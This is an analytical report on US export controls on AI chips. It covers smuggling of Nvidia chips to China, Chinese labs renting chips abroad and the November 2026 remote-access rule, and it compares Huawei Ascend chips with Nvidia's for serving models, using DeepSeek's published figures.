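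SemiAnalysis estimated in December 2026 that the restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity to run. If an H100 takes about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the number of H100-equivalents could be higher. The estimate is within Epoch AI's range for 2025 but well above its median, which is plausible after another year of smuggling.

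The Financial Times estimated that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after Washington tightened the controls in 2025, based on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the trade. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* notes that the chips included B200s. At $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips, and fewer if the smugglers charged a premium.

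Prosecutions cover only a small part of this trade. On the day Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Wire China reported that many were H200s. At the same assumed price, the case involved about 5,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

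Smuggling methods vary. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced chips through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia, and mapped the ownership of one importer that had handled $4.6 billion worth. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* cites six people who told The Information that companies legally installed servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Southeast Asian data centres, where Nvidia or its partners checked them. According to the six, dealers then took the servers apart, falsely declared them at customs and rebuilt them in China.

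The dealers in that account mostly used eight-chip servers, which are easier to move than Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Smuggling may therefore supply good chips without the fast links needed to serve very large mixture-of-experts models quickly. If the account is right, DeepSeek was using the chips to train its next model, so they would have helped its users only indirectly, by freeing other chips for serving.

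Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had admitted that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. His admission makes the estimates harder to dismiss as speculation, but it doesn't show which is most accurate.

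The senators were also concerned about chips that never enter China. In his opening statement, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

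## Renting restricted chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country, an arrangement known as remote access. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, would buy, install and own the chips. The Chinese company would send its software and data over the network, run the job and download the results, so no chip entered China.

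Renting the chips was legal because BIS didn't treat the sale of computing time as an export. The agency took that position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Alibaba could therefore rent B200s owned by someone else, even though it couldn't buy them for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence that BIS would probably refuse.

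### How much Chinese companies rented, and for what

The size of this market is hard to measure. The most detailed evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies AI computing in Southeast Asia. Reuters reviewed its internal records and found about $13.3 billion in deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in the records. It agreed to billions of dollars in refundable deposits and secured computing capacity through 2028, including systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

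The $13.3 billion can't be converted into a number of chips because it combines contracts with deposits, loans and linked transactions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that some of the chips in Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia may have gone to China instead of staying in Southeast Asia, which would make them part of the smuggling trade.

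The business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the new rule also indicates the scale of renting. SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of such AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, or about $63,000 a year, so $12.58 billion would rent about 67,000 B300s for three years. The number could be higher, since long contracts usually cost less per hour, or lower if some of the business didn't involve Chinese customers. Even so, the estimate suggests that renting mattered at least as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China, which were roughly 80,000 older chips in the third quarter of 2026.

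Both big Chinese companies and independent labs rented chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The same article cites people familiar with Moonshot AI and Z.ai who expect new models to take longer without overseas computing power, which implies that both labs used rented chips for development, including training.

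There is much less evidence that Chinese labs used rented chips to serve users. Z.ai says it serves its models on Chinese chips, and Nvidia's advantage matters most in training. Training can also happen far from users, while a chatbot for people in China is easier to run there because their personal data doesn't have to leave the country. Renting chips abroad for training still helped labs serve users by freeing up chips in China.

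The US government examined the practice more closely after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 12 November, Chinese companies were rushing to reserve capacity before the rules changed. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says this account comes from three unnamed people.

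### What the rule requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, meaning that BIS put it into force before asking for public comments. The text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains two separate licence requirements:

| | Renting to Chinese companies | Shipping to five countries |
|---|---|---|
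| Location of the data centre | Any country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| Customers it covers | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | All, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States |
| Threshold | More than 12 million TPP of computing power for the customers above | None beyond the usual definition of a controlled chip |
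| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | US companies, if the exporter files reports |

The first requirement applies to whoever exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. This could be Nvidia, a server maker or the data centre's owner, but not the Chinese customer. They need a licence if they have "knowledge" that the data centre will provide that much computing power, directly or indirectly, to the companies in the table. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by failing to ask. The rule also requires sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Alibaba's Singapore unit counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is in China. A start-up with Chinese founders would apparently fall outside the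 rule if its headquarters and parent were in Singapore.

A later change of use can also trigger the licence requirement. If a data centre bought its chips for Malaysian customers and then rents more than 12 million TPP to Alibaba, the owner or operator needs a licence at that point.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, under the rule, they "face future export restrictions". This threatens their next shipment of chips more directly than the machines they already have. But a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon struggle to compete, so the threat may be enough to make them comply. Sellers can also complete some shipments that were already on their way on 19 November, if they finish by 21 December.

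Some press accounts differ from the rule's text. Johnson says the restricted data centres are in countries under US arms embargoes, but the embargo list determines which customers the rule covers, and the data centre can be anywhere. AIAIAI.FYI says the rule treats remote access as an export, but the text applies the licence requirement to the chips. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it completely.

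A sale of chips within the United States isn't an export, so the rule doesn't seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government regulate remote access to chips directly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications for rented computing case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on sales, which presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants to buy the same chips for a data centre abroad. The practical difference depends on how many licences BIS grants.

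The rule also tightens checks on foundries and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

### What a cluster below the threshold can do

The threshold of 12,000,000 applies to the combined TPP of all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 gives 757 chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which gives about 333. Press reports of roughly 750 H100s or 330 B200s are therefore correct.

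| Chip | Most chips below the threshold | Total memory | Total memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 61 TB | 2,540 TB/s |
| H200 | 757 | 107 TB | 3,630 TB/s |
| B200 | about 333 | 64 TB | 2,660 TB/s |

Because TPP does not measure memory, the H200 is the best chip for serving models within this limit. In total, 757 H200s have about two thirds more memory than 333 B200s and 36 per cent more combined memory bandwidth.

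In February 2025, DeepSeek served its models on chips with a combined TPP averaging about 29 million, or 2.4 times the new threshold. A cluster of 94 eight-chip servers would fall just below the threshold and could handle about 41 per cent of DeepSeek's traffic. By the earlier estimates, it could serve about 11 million people who each had ten short exchanges a day, or about a fifth fewer if it had to handle peak daily demand.

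Kimi K3 is much larger, and agents use far more tokens. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a B200 running K3 processed 6,192 tokens a second when each user received 30 a second. At that rate, 330 B200s would process about 2 million tokens a second, including cached input. In a day, they could complete nearly 60,000 of the 50-step agent tasks described earlier, enough for about 6,000 people running ten each. A cluster below the threshold could therefore support a large chatbot service on a modest model, but only a small service for programmers on a leading one.

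A cluster of 757 H100s would be of little use for training a leading model. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with as many active parameters as K3 on 30 trillion tokens would take about 19 septillion (1.9 × 10²⁵) operations. The cluster would need about two years to do this if it sustained 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed.

A lab might try to get around the limit by renting just under 12 million TPP at each of several sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training across several sites would almost certainly link them. Serving is easier to divide, because each site can hold its own copy of the model and serve its own users. But if the lab sent each request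 to the least busy site, it would be balancing workloads, and BIS might count the sites as one. A lab that used one site for customers in Brazil and another for customers in Europe would have a better case for having them counted separately, although each site would need enough chips for its own busiest hour.

### Early effects

Most of the early evidence comes from anonymous sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but hadn't done so by 26 November, two people told The Business Times. The model has roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of the two blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to stop other companies from distilling their models.

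The new rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was behind schedule in November, since it had been in force for only a week, but it may delay the model further. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The same person said the chip restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match those with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, the shortage may harm Z.ai less than the delay suggests, and a smaller model should also need fewer chips to serve.

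Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That is the worst case, and case-by-case licensing could leave the company with some access. The forecast suggests that Moonshot can't easily replace its rented chips with chips in China, because it would have to take some of those from serving users. Suppose a lab serves users with 10,000 chips at home and trains on 5,000 equivalent chips abroad. If it loses the rented chips, it has to cut its serving capacity in half to keep training at the same pace.

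Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that sellers of Nvidia chips have told specialised AI cloud companies they won't supply them if any capacity goes to Chinese firms. A Chinese customer with 100 H100s would use less than a seventh of the threshold, but a seller can't easily monitor whether that customer later rents more, so refusing is safer. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also describes investors pulling back from business connected with China. For a small lab that needs only a few hundred chips, this caution may matter more than the rule itself.

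Data centres in Asia are now looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The fall is consistent with Chinese demand leaving the market, but prices also change for other reasons. If the data centres find new customers quickly, the rule will move computing power from Chinese companies to their competitors and leave little of it idle.

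### Will labs train at home and serve from abroad?

SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese labs may respond by training in China and serving users from overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The threshold encourages this because a few hundred chips are useful for serving but not for training a leading model. A lab could also train on the licensed H200s that have reached China and serve its foreign customers from small clusters near them.

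But this division of work suits Chinese chips badly, since they can replace Nvidia's more easily in serving than in training. Moving training to China would also add to the load on the domestic chips that serve Chinese users. And the rule doesn't exempt serving. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites "training or running" advanced models as reasons for the control, so a lab that wants to serve millions of agent users from one overseas data centre would need its supplier to get a licence.

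Letting foreign companies host an open-weight model looks easier. If a Singaporean cloud company downloads Moonshot's K3 and serves it to customers in Europe, it provides computing power to those customers, not to Moonshot. On a plain reading, the remote-access requirement doesn't apply, even though a Chinese lab developed the model. The cloud company would still need a licence to import new controlled chips into Singapore, whatever model it ran on them.

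The answer could change if Moonshot sent its own customers' requests to the host, because the host would then provide computing power for a Chinese company. The same problem could arise if the host sold large amounts of access to companies in China. GitHub avoids both problems by hosting a Kimi model for its own users, so American chips can still serve open-weight models to foreign users.

China may impose its own limits on serving models from abroad. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A lab could therefore serve a restricted model to foreigners from a data centre in China without a Chinese export licence, but might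 need one to copy the model to a server in Malaysia.

The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. K3 should therefore be easy to deploy abroad, while a private model that falls under the controls could need one government's approval for the model and the other's for the chips. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

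### The case for the rule and the objections

The US government mainly argues that if a Chinese company can't buy a B200, it shouldn't be able to rent one across the border. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. In the rule itself, BIS warns that advanced models could help foreign militaries and intelligence services develop weapons, conduct cyberattacks and spread disinformation. The rule exempts recommender systems because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat.

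One argument for renting chips rather than selling them is that they stay outside China, where the operator can cut off a customer. This argument is stronger for serving models than for training them. A lab that loses its rented chips immediately loses the serving capacity they provided, but once it has trained a model, it can download the weights and keep them even if it is later cut off.

The rule also fits poorly with the government's policy on the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended H200 sales as good for American technology, and renting also keeps Chinese developers on American hardware. According to BIS, the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the new rule and directed its release, which suggests that BIS officials may not have been the main force behind it. Stan reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*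 (2026) that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called this process unprecedented in their experience.

Cloud and data-centre operators now have to trace who ultimately owns each customer and add up how much computing power the Chinese ones use. In August, Wang (2026) had already expected compliance costs to rise for operators in Southeast Asia (*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*). Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS combines linked sites. The firm also finds some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". If BIS is right about those rentals, operators could be liable for business they had thought was legal.

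The exemption for American companies gives the five countries an obvious grievance. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia if its supplier files monthly reports, while a Malaysian company needs a licence for the same chips, even if it has no Chinese customers. Washington is also threatening to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia has cooperated so far and plans to warn its data centres about companies on US blacklists.

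In January 2025, Nvidia argued that the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide restrictions would weaken American competitiveness. The November 2026 rule is narrower, but it affects some of the same countries, and buyers there may turn to other suppliers if licences take too long. Nvidia probably won't lose many sales while demand for its chips exceeds supply. The risk would be greater if Chinese companies could make enough good chips to supply those countries.

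## How Chinese AI chips perform at serving models

A Chinese lab that loses access to Nvidia's chips must serve its users with domestic ones, so its capacity depends on how many tokens each chip can produce. The best evidence on their performance comes from DeepSeek, which published live figures on 1 December 2026 for one of its models running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Each Huawei chip earned 37 per cent as much per hour as a competitor's chip, almost certainly one from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

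### Specifications and roadmaps

Huawei plans to release a new generation of AI chips about once a year. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, announced the chips' specifications and release dates up to 2028. The table compares these chips with the two that Nvidia has at times been able to sell in China and with the B200, which it can't sell there.

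| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory | Memory speed | Rated power | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 (whole numbers only) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | – | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (announced) | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | – | early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (announced) | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | – | late 2026 |
| Ascend 960 | 2,000 (announced) | 288 GB (announced) | 9.6 TB/s (announced) | – | late 2027 (announced) |
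| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 700 W | 2024 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,000 W | late 2024 |

Xu gave no power ratings with the Ascend specifications. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should double the 960's arithmetic speed again.

Other Chinese designers have published less. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, launched its Zhenwu 810E in January 2026 with 96 gigabytes of memory and links of 700 gigabytes a second. Cambricon has said little about its Siyuan 590, which Chinese press reports usually rate close to Nvidia's A100, released in 2020.

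The newer 950 does fewer 8-bit operations per second than the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller pieces are easier to make without defects. But the 950 can handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers with a fractional part, which recent models such as DeepSeek's V4 use.

The chips customers receive can also be slower than Huawei announced. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives the 950DT's 8-bit speed as 804 trillion operations a second, a fifth below the announced figure. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Only some of the silicon meets the full specification, so Huawei sorts its parts by quality and pairs weaker processors with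 weaker memory, whereas Nvidia sorts only the processors. Two chips sold under the same name may therefore serve different numbers of users.

### One chip for prefill and another for decode

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but different memory. PR stands for prefill and recommendation, and DT for decode and training. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, so Huawei gives the 950PR cheaper and slower memory. The 950DT's memory is 2.5 times as fast, which suits decode.

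With the earlier example of a model with 40 billion one-byte parameters, all of them active, either version of the 950 needs at least 0.8 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt, compared with 2.7 seconds for an H20 and 0.2 for a B200. To write answers for 20 users with one-gigabyte caches each, a chip has to read 60 gigabytes per step. This limits the 950PR to about 530 tokens a second and the 950DT to about 1,330, the same as the H20. A lab that replaced its H20s with 950DTs would therefore gain a lot in prefill but very little in decode, at least with small batches.

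Xu presents the two versions as a way to save customers money. Epoch AI offers another explanation, that Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all its chips and reserves what it has for the 950DT. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM, but a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is more like the memory used in phones and laptops. Both explanations can be true, since slow memory harms prefill the least.

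Labs don't have to follow Huawei's split between prefill and decode chips. DeepSeek's December figures cover both prefill and decode on the 950DT, so DeepSeek was using the more expensive memory for at least some of its prefill work.

### Supernodes

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its Atlas 900 A3 supernode, launched in March 2025, connects up to 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack. Huawei's cloud division rents it out as the CloudMatrix384. By September 2025, Huawei had installed more than 300 of these supernodes for over 20 customers.

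Huawei's machine with 384 910C chips has about 49 terabytes of memory in total and can read it at 1,230 terabytes a second. An NVL72 with 72 Blackwell chips has about 14 terabytes and can read it at 576 terabytes a second. The Huawei machine has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory speed, even though each of its chips is weaker.

Adding up the chips this way is fair only if the links between them are fast enough, because a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens from chip to chip in nearly every layer. An ordinary server has fast links among its eight chips, but the links between servers are much slower. A supernode connects all its chips with fast links. Each Ascend 950 can exchange 2 terabytes a second with other chips, slightly more than a B200, though it has less than a quarter of the B200's arithmetic speed.

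SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's smaller NVL72. It uses about 1.8 times as much power per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth.

It also needs a more complicated network. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so a supernode that fills a room needs optical links, which are less reliable. SemiAnalysis counted nearly 7,000 optical transceivers in the CloudMatrix384, or 18 per chip. Xu says Huawei redesigned the components to make optical links 100 times more reliable, and that the network detects a fault and switches to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, so that faults don't disrupt software.

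Machines with more chips also have more frequent chip failures. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a supernode of 384 would have a failure about every five days. Huawei's next supernode, the Atlas 950, links up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, 32 of which hold only networking equipment. At the same failure rate, one of its chips would fail about every five hours. A serving system can move its users to other chips, while a training run may have to go back to its last saved state.

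Serving doesn't need machines of that size. 卜 reports in *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* that DeepSeek runs prefill on ordinary eight-chip servers and decode on supernodes of 64 to 128 chips. Spreading the experts across more chips helps only while memory speed is the bottleneck. After that, extra chips mainly add communication.

The gains also seem to come mostly from adding chips, judging by Huawei's projections. The company expects the Atlas 950 to generate 26.5 times as many tokens a second as the Atlas 900 A3, with 21 times as many chips. Each chip would therefore produce only about a quarter more, and some of that gain may come from the newer system's use of 4-bit numbers. Xu boasted that the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips as the NVL144 system Nvidia planned for 2026 and 6.7 times the computing power. Each Nvidia chip would therefore be about 8.5 times as powerful as a 950DT.

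### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on the CloudMatrix384

Zuo, Lin and colleagues from Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow published the first detailed measurements in June 2025, in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. They ran DeepSeek's R1 on the 910C, splitting prefill, decode and cache storage into three groups of machines that they could enlarge independently. They rounded the model's numbers to 8-bit integers because the 910C can't calculate with R1's original 8-bit format.

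Each chip processed 6,688 tokens a second from prompts of about 4,000 tokens. It generated 1,943 tokens a second with the time between a user's tokens kept below 50 milliseconds, so each user received at least 20 tokens a second. Lowering that limit to 15 milliseconds made answers about three times as fast but cut each chip's output by nearly three quarters, to 538 tokens a second.

These speeds were close to those of Nvidia's older chips. In the LMSYS test of 2025, each H100 processed about 6,540 input tokens a second and generated 2,790, with shorter prompts than Huawei's. DeepSeek's own H800s each generated 1,850 tokens a second for live users, with each user also receiving about 20 a second. Huawei's engineers tested the 910C under controlled conditions with uniform prompts rather than on live traffic. The paper shows what experts could get out of the chip in 2025, but most Chinese labs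 would have had trouble matching their results then.

### DeepSeek's live figures for the Ascend 950DT

DeepSeek's December 2026 release is stronger evidence because it covers paying customers. The company published the Ascend version of the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash. The code is part of DeepInfer, a serving program that also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the figures DeepSeek released with the code, which come from two hours of normal operation.

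Requests averaged 98,440 input tokens, and 97.2 per cent of the input came from the cache, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens in the average request, which made it possible for half of the users to receive their first token within 277 milliseconds. Each user got about 138 tokens a second, nearly seven times the speed of DeepSeek's service in February 2025.

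At full load, each 950DT processed 26,030 new input tokens a second, or 929,600 including tokens from the cache. The larger number depends much more on how repetitive agents' requests are than on the chip.

赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, compares the chips by hourly revenue. At 80 per cent load and off-peak prices, an Ascend 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour and the competing chip earned 318.1. DeepSeek didn't name the competing chip, but 赵 concludes that it was a B200 or GB200 because the repository lists only Blackwell and the Ascend 950 as supported hardware. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) puts the Ascend's throughput at 33 per cent of the competing chip's in prefill and 42 per cent in decode.

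The repository also contains charts from controlled tests on both chips. These hold a good deal fixed. Both systems ran the same model with its experts spread over 64 chips, contexts of 130,000 tokens, and drafts of three tokens, of which the main model accepted 75 per cent. 钛媒体's contributor read the following values off the decode charts. The speeds per user follow by division:

| Users per chip | Tokens per second, 950DT | Tokens per second, B200 | 950DT as share of B200 | Speed per user, 950DT | Speed per user, B200 |
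|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 | 108 |

The 93 per cent figure overstates how close the Huawei chip comes to Nvidia's, because eight users take up little of a B200's capacity. 钛媒体 suggests that DeepSeek's live service runs at about 64 users per chip, since the speed there is close to 138 tokens a second, and that the fair ratio is therefore 47 per cent. Even that ratio overstates the 950DT's performance, because at 64 users the B200 also serves each user twice as fast.

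An operator who promised each user a certain speed would put more users on the B200. At 131 tokens a second per user, a B200 could serve between 128 and 256 users and produce about 26,500 tokens a second in total. The 950DT's 8,400 is 32 per cent of that. The ratio is 31 per cent at 213 tokens a second per user and 30 per cent at 294. At each of these speeds, a 950DT therefore does a little under a third of a B200's decode work. The live ratio of 42 per cent may be higher because users of the other chips got faster answers.

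In the charts, the 950DT's prefill speed is 37 per cent of a B200's, twice what its rated arithmetic speed would suggest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* helps explain this, since the model uses only 8 billion active parameters for each input token. At two operations per parameter, the 950DT's 31,900 tokens a second take about 510 trillion operations a second, or 63 per cent of its rated 804 trillion. The B200's 87,500 tokens a second take 1,400 trillion, or 31 per cent of its rating, so this model leaves much of the Nvidia chip's arithmetic speed unused.

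### What the comparison leaves out

Price matters as much as speed to a lab with a fixed budget. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. If a B200 also costs twice as much as a 950DT, DeepSeek earns about a quarter less per dollar spent on Huawei's chips than on B200s. Huawei's chips can still be very profitable. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, earning 117.9 yuan an hour would cover a 950DT's $20,000 price in 50 days, not counting electricity, servers, storage, staff and research. A lab earning that much would want as many 950DTs as it could get.

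The gap is probably wider per unit of electricity. A B200 draws about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the server and data centre, according to Shan and colleagues. With 37 per cent of the B200's revenue, a 950DT would have to draw less than 0.8 kilowatts to match its revenue per unit of electricity. The 910C drew nearly 1.5 kilowatts in the CloudMatrix384. If the 950DT draws the same, it uses about 1.8 times as much electricity as a B200 for the same work.

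The comparison also covers only one model, V4.1-Flash, which is a favourable choice for Ascend chips. Shan and colleagues note that DeepSeek designed the V4 series partly with these chips in mind. V4.1-Flash also has a tiny cache and few active parameters, which suits a chip with limited arithmetic and memory speed. A model such as Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, could give a different ratio.

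All the figures come from DeepSeek, which depends on Huawei for hardware and has helped design Huawei's supernodes. But DeepSeek has published the code, so other owners of the two chips can repeat the tests. They may get slightly lower speeds, because the public version leaves out some hand-tuned code and runs up to 5 per cent slower than DeepSeek's internal version.

### CUDA, CANN and the work of moving a model

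A chip's speed is of little use without software written for it. A model consists of thousands of operations, such as multiplying two tables or picking the most relevant cache entries. Each type of operation needs a small program called a kernel, which controls how the chip divides the work among its cores and when it fetches data from memory. A slow kernel can leave most of the chip idle.

Developers write kernels for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a software platform Nvidia has been building for nearly 20 years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Because most AI researchers use Nvidia chips, they usually write and test new kernels for CUDA first. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says that teams working with Huawei's Ascend chips had to spend a long time adapting software tuned for CUDA.

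Developers can't translate CUDA code line by line for an Ascend chip, because it does matrix multiplication on one type of core and most other calculations on another, and each type runs its own program. They have to keep both types busy and overlap data transfers between chips with computation. They also have to adapt the software around the kernels, including the cache, the request queue and the rules for recovering from failures.

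Even experts make mistakes that are hard to notice. When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, one of Nvidia's serving programs contained a kernel that worked only for models with a width of 4,096 numbers, while V4-Pro has a width of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected the model. The program then ran without crashing but produced wrong results. SemiAnalysis found and fixed the problem more than a week later.

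Huawei has reduced this disadvantage considerably. In August 2025, it promised to open most of CANN's source code so that outside developers could improve it. When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, only CUDA could run it properly on the first day. When V4 came out in April 2026, Shan and colleagues found that both CUDA and CANN worked from the start, while software from the American chip designer AMD was too slow to use. DeepSeek served part of its V4 traffic on Huawei chips from the first day.

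DeepSeek has done much of the work itself. In September 2026, it released versions of six of its basic tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. One of the tools, the programming language TileLang, lets programmers write a kernel once and compile it for different chips. Shan and Patel see this as a trade in which Huawei supplies hardware DeepSeek can't get elsewhere, and DeepSeek supplies the demanding workloads Huawei needs to improve that hardware. They expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's software by 2028, or even 2027.

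Better kernels may not close the remaining gap. By late November, DeepSeek's attention kernels on Huawei's Ascend 950 reached 98.5 per cent of the chip's limit in prefill and 86.1 per cent in decode, according to 赵. That was 425 and 372 trillion operations a second, compared with 1,350 and 1,024 trillion on Nvidia's B200. If the B200 does this work with 16-bit numbers, it reached only about 60 and 45 per cent of its rated speed, so it has more room for improvement on this operation than the Ascend 950.

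### Why serving is easier to move than training

A lab that serves a single model needs a fixed set of kernels. Once its engineers have tuned them, they can use them on thousands of chips, and other companies can reuse them. For example, the serving program SGLang has a guide to running V4-Flash on Ascend chips that covers speculative decoding and separating prefill from decode (SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*).

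Training needs more kinds of kernels than serving, including those that update the parameters. Researchers also keep changing the model's design, and each change may need new kernels before they can test it. Small numerical errors matter more in training because they can build up over weeks and spoil the model, while an error in serving affects one answer. All the chips must also stay synchronized, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others.

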